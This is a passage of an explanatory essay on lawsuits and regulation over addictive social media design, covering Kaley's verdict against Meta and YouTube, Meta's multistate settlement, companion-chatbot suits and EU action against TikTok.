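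Kaley's lawyers blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications, algorithmic recommendations and beauty filters. They concentrated on design because Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects companies from liability for what their users post. For the same reason, Judge Carolyn Kuhl instructed the jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos that Kaley had seen. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the companies repeatedly objected during the five-week trial that the questions were straying into content.

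Design and content are hard to separate, because an endless feed keeps people scrolling only if the content interests them. But design can have its own effect. In the Netflix experiment, people watched less without autoplay, although the catalogue was the same. The jurors had no such comparison for Kaley, so they had to imagine her childhood with the same videos and friends but a feed that ended.

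The jury had to decide whether the companies had been negligent, which means failing to take reasonable care, and whether this was a "substantial factor" in Kaley's harm. It did not have to be the only cause, or even the main one. Meta pointed to medical records that indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. Kaley testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes she had, and that she withdrew from her friends and family. She also described social media as a creative outlet and an escape from bullying. These accounts can all be true, and under the substantial-factor test a jury can accept Meta's account of her family and still find against the company.

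On 25 March 2026 the jurors found for Kaley by ten votes to two, one more than the nine California requires in a civil case. They awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 per cent. Meta's share, $4.2 million, equals about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. California allows punitive damages only where the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not".

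Judge Kuhl refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. When deciding whether to overturn a verdict, a judge asks whether the evidence could support it, not whether she agrees with it. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and YouTube followed on 13 July. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), one of YouTube's main arguments at the trial was that it is not a social media platform.

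The verdict concerns one person, whose case lawyers selected from thousands and The Salt Lake Tribune describes as one of the strongest. It is compatible with the small average effects in the deactivation experiments, because a product can seriously harm a few people while doing little harm to most. The verdict also does not settle the clinical dispute over whether social media addiction exists, because the jurors could find negligence without deciding that question. Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, rejected the idea that Instagram is "clinically" addictive.

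It is also unclear whether Kaley's use was compulsive, in the sense that she continued against her own considered wish. She testified that all she wanted was to stay on her feeds, which describes a craving but not a struggle to stop. Frankfurt's theory is also hard to apply to a nine-year-old, who may not yet have a settled view about which of her desires she wants to act on. This is one reason adults make some decisions for children, and why evidence from children's cases does not easily apply to someone like Marta.

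### New Mexico, and Meta's settlement with the states

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that the company had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and failed to protect young users from sexual predators. The case was mainly about false assurances, so it is weak evidence about compulsive use, though it may bear on the autonomy of parents who let their children join because they believed those assurances. In a second phase, a judge was to consider whether Meta had created a public nuisance. Meta disagreed with the verdict and said it would appeal.

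The largest case opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Four states accused Meta of designing features that led children and teenagers to use its platforms compulsively, and of hiding the risks. Federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had refused in June to decide the main claims without a trial because the two sides disagreed about important facts. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in the first week that the company put profits ahead of safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. Mosseri had only begun testifying when the trial stopped. On 26 August, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Zuckerberg was therefore never cross-examined in that trial, as Jackson (2026) points out in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*.

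Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years and admitted no wrongdoing. Even the full amount works out at less than 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue per year. The changes to its products may matter more. The list in California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) includes these terms for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift;
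- no access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent allows it;
- no notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. or during school hours, by default;
- no like counts and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
- the option of a feed that is not personalised.

According to GBH (2026), teenagers will also see prompts that offer to turn off autoplay and personalised feeds. About $5 billion of the settlement money depends on whether Meta's rivals accept similar obligations. If they do, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night-time block grows to nine hours. The settlement leaves infinite scroll in place, which the Stanford researcher Jennifer King criticises in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

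Unlike the limits in *Digital Addiction*, which adults chose for themselves, these are imposed by somebody else and so take away an option, whatever good they do. A 17-year-old who organises a school play on Instagram for three hours on a Saturday would have to ask a parent for the third hour. David Greene, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to this in Techdirt's *Meta’s $17 Billion Settlement Is A Bad Deal For Teens* (2026). He adds that parents who adjust the settings will learn a great deal about their children's online lives, and that Meta will have to estimate adults' ages too. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, by contrast thinks the agreement relies too much on parents and does not change the algorithms that keep children on the platforms.

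No experiment has yet measured the effect of a default limit, so the settlement could produce useful evidence. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data. Since the limit ends when a user turns 18, the auditor could compare how much people use Instagram just before and just after that birthday, and ask them which arrangement they preferred. But the public may learn little of this, because only summaries of the auditor's findings will be released, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The settlement still needed Judge Rogers's approval when the parties announced it.

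TikTok reached a similar agreement with Alabama a month later. The state gets $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with the company. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) finds TikTok's promises weak compared with Meta's. She also objects to both deals on constitutional grounds. She argues that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, would prevent states from imposing many such rules by law, and that a private agreement lets them get the same result without giving the affected users a chance to challenge it.

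### Cases that end before a verdict

Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. Judges have chosen a few as "bellwethers", test cases that should show both sides how juries react and what a claim is worth. After Kaley's verdict, the companies mostly kept these cases from reaching juries. TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled one that was due for trial in July, and the plaintiff then dropped her claim against Meta. Two teenagers, Kadence and Shawna, were due to have their claims heard together in Los Angeles in the autumn. TikTok and YouTube settled first, then Meta at the end of October and Snap on 2 November, in the week set for opening statements. The terms are confidential.

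Sarah Gardner of the campaign group Heat Initiative concludes that Snap settled because it was afraid of what its documents would reveal. She may be right, but a company with nothing to hide might also have settled. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, argues in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) that companies are settling even cases they might win. They have a decent defence, since it is hard to prove that one feature harmed one person, but they do not trust juries to accept it from unpopular defendants.

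A rough calculation shows how little even a huge settlement reveals. Meta told the court in Oakland that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts called unlikely, if not impossible. Taken literally, it would have made $17 billion a reasonable price for avoiding a very small risk:

17 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 1.2 per cent

If the realistic penalty was $50 billion, the same payment would make sense at about a one-in-three risk of losing. The size of the payment alone does not show whether Meta expected to lose. Meta also saved legal costs, spared its chief executive another cross-examination and gained a chance to bind its competitors to the same rules.

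Settlements also make the verdicts an unrepresentative sample of the cases, because parties can settle when they expect to lose. Eric Goldman, another law professor, makes much the same point about bellwether trials, which he compares to statistical sampling. Even a long run of verdicts would therefore provide little evidence of how many users the platforms have harmed.

### Lawsuits over companion chatbots

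In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot character, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's replies as protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and those of several other families. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over their son's death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

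A chatbot's replies come from the company's own software, so it is harder for the company to argue that other people posted the content than it would be for a social media feed. Transcripts preserve both sides of the conversation, so a court can read what the chatbot wrote when a user said that he was in trouble. But they can't show what he would have done without the chatbot, and a handful of tragedies is too few to establish how common such conversations are.

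### TikTok and "autopilot mode"

European regulators can examine a whole service rather than one user at a time. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their design creates and to take effective measures against those risks. On 6 February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had done neither.

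In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission argues that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations keep "rewarding" people with new videos, which feeds the urge to keep scrolling and shifts the brain into "autopilot mode". Research suggests this may lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control. The Commission also preliminarily finds that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, that its time-management tools are too easy to dismiss, and that its parental controls take time and skill to set up. The Commission relied on TikTok's internal data and documents, the company's answers to official questions, published research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction.

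A spokesman said that TikTok is "by far" the platform that 13- to 18-year-olds in the EU use most after midnight, and that 7 per cent of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on it (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings*).

TikTok's own test of its 60-minute prompt gives good support to the criticism of the tools. The inference from autopilot to compulsion is weaker, because people do many things on autopilot, including driving to work, without wishing they could stop. A 15-year-old who is on TikTok at one in the morning may be fighting the urge to continue or enjoying herself, and the records look the same either way. She will be tired at school in both cases, which is a reason to protect her sleep, but she has lost control of her evening only if she was trying to stop.

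The Commission may not need to settle this, because under the Act it has to show that TikTok failed to examine a risk properly or do enough about it, not that any particular teenager used the app compulsively. A company that had studied the night-time figures and found that most of these teenagers were happy with their habits would be in a better position than one that had not studied them.

The Commission wants TikTok to change its basic design, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks and adapting its recommender system. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and "entirely meritless". The company promised to challenge them by every means available. Edward Taelman, a partner at the law firm Crowell & Moring, told Daher that the Commission was in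 effect asking for a less "attractive" app.

The Commission added preliminary findings about the protection of minors to the case in July. On 6 November it published *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, about "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, says this closely matches Amnesty International's research on children who had shown an interest in videos about mental health. All these findings were still preliminary in mid-November 2026. TikTok can still respond, and if the Commission confirms them, it can impose a fine of up to 6 per cent of annual worldwide turnover.

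### What an authority has to prove

Two European laws and one proposed law deal with manipulation or compulsive use, and they require very different kinds of proof. The AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The Digital Services Act has a rule against deceptive interfaces as well as rules on risk. The Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it.

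| Rule | Who has to obey it | What an authority has to prove | Proof of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: manipulation ban | Anyone who supplies or uses an AI system | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique materially distorted behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to decide, and led to a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
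| Digital Services Act: interfaces | Online platforms | The interface deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs free and informed decisions | Not required |
| Digital Services Act: risk | Very large platforms and search engines | The company assessed a serious risk badly or did too little about it | A risk is enough |
| Digital Fairness Act: interfaces (proposed) | Any trader with an online interface | The design is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or to materially distort their economic behaviour | Not required |
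| Digital Fairness Act: blacklist (proposed) | The same traders | The interface uses a listed pattern | Not required |
| Digital Fairness Act: addictive features (proposed) | Traders whose services have such features | Users have no accessible and effective way to switch them off | Not required |

Suppose Marta lives in the EU and complains about the notification the app timed for a lonely Sunday night. Under the AI Act, an authority could argue that the timing influenced her without her knowledge. It could rely on the technique's effect rather than its objective, without proving that anyone meant to harm her. But it would have to show that the technique was manipulative, that she would otherwise have kept reading her book, and that significant harm was at least likely. One lost evening is not significant harm, but years of lost sleep might be if the authority could trace them to the messages.

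The Digital Services Act doesn't require proof of harm, but its rule on interfaces excludes practices that existing consumer and data-protection law already covers, so it covers less than its wording suggests. The proposed Digital Fairness Act uses nearly the same words without that exception, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, and would apply to every business with an online interface. It would cover Netflix, for example, which falls outside the platform rules because it doesn't host its users' posts.

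Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that under the proposal, continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision". This definition matters particularly for feeds. Consumer law has traditionally been about buying things, and Marta bought nothing between half past nine and eleven on the night of the brake video, but her staying could now count as a decision that the law protects.

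Under the general ban, judges would still have to decide what "manipulate" means, a question philosophers also face. If manipulation requires a trick, the ban would allow an honest message sent at a cleverly chosen moment, but if careless influence is enough, it could cover most feeds ranked by engagement. A blacklist avoids this problem by naming the banned patterns. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) gives the example of a false claim that a product is almost sold out, which an inspector can check against the shop's stock records without asking what any customer believed. Because designers can invent patterns that are not on the list, the Commission would have the power to add more without a new law.

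### Too much law, or too little

Apple, Google and TikTok all told the Commission during its consultation that existing law already deals with these harms. A commentary from the European Policy Centre, a think tank, *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech*, grants the argument only "surface appeal". The companies are partly right about themselves. TikTok already faces a possible fine over infinite scroll under the Digital Services Act, and a second law on the same feature could lead to two investigations of one design. The argument is much weaker for the shops, games and streaming services that the platform rules do not cover. In August 2025, Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* observed that "addictive design" had no official legal definition, so a company could hardly know when its design had become addictive in the legal sense.

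Consumer groups mostly welcome the proposal. BEUC expects it to set clearer limits (*EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, 2026). Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) had called for an ambitious law, arguing that manipulative and addictive design follows predictably from business models built on engagement. The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time (cited in Domínguez de Olazábal, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, 2026). Any such figure depends on how many hours online count as lost, and the measured and modelled estimates of this in *Digital Addiction* differed by a factor of about two.

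Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal leaves too much to users. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a ban on loot boxes (paid random prizes in games) for minors, but only an off switch for addictive features. An off switch has the advantage of letting the contented chess viewer keep his endless feed, but few of the people in *Digital Addiction* were already using an app to limit their phone use. If autoplay and infinite scroll were off by default, the chess viewer could turn them back on with a few taps, and the change would also reach people who never open the settings menu.
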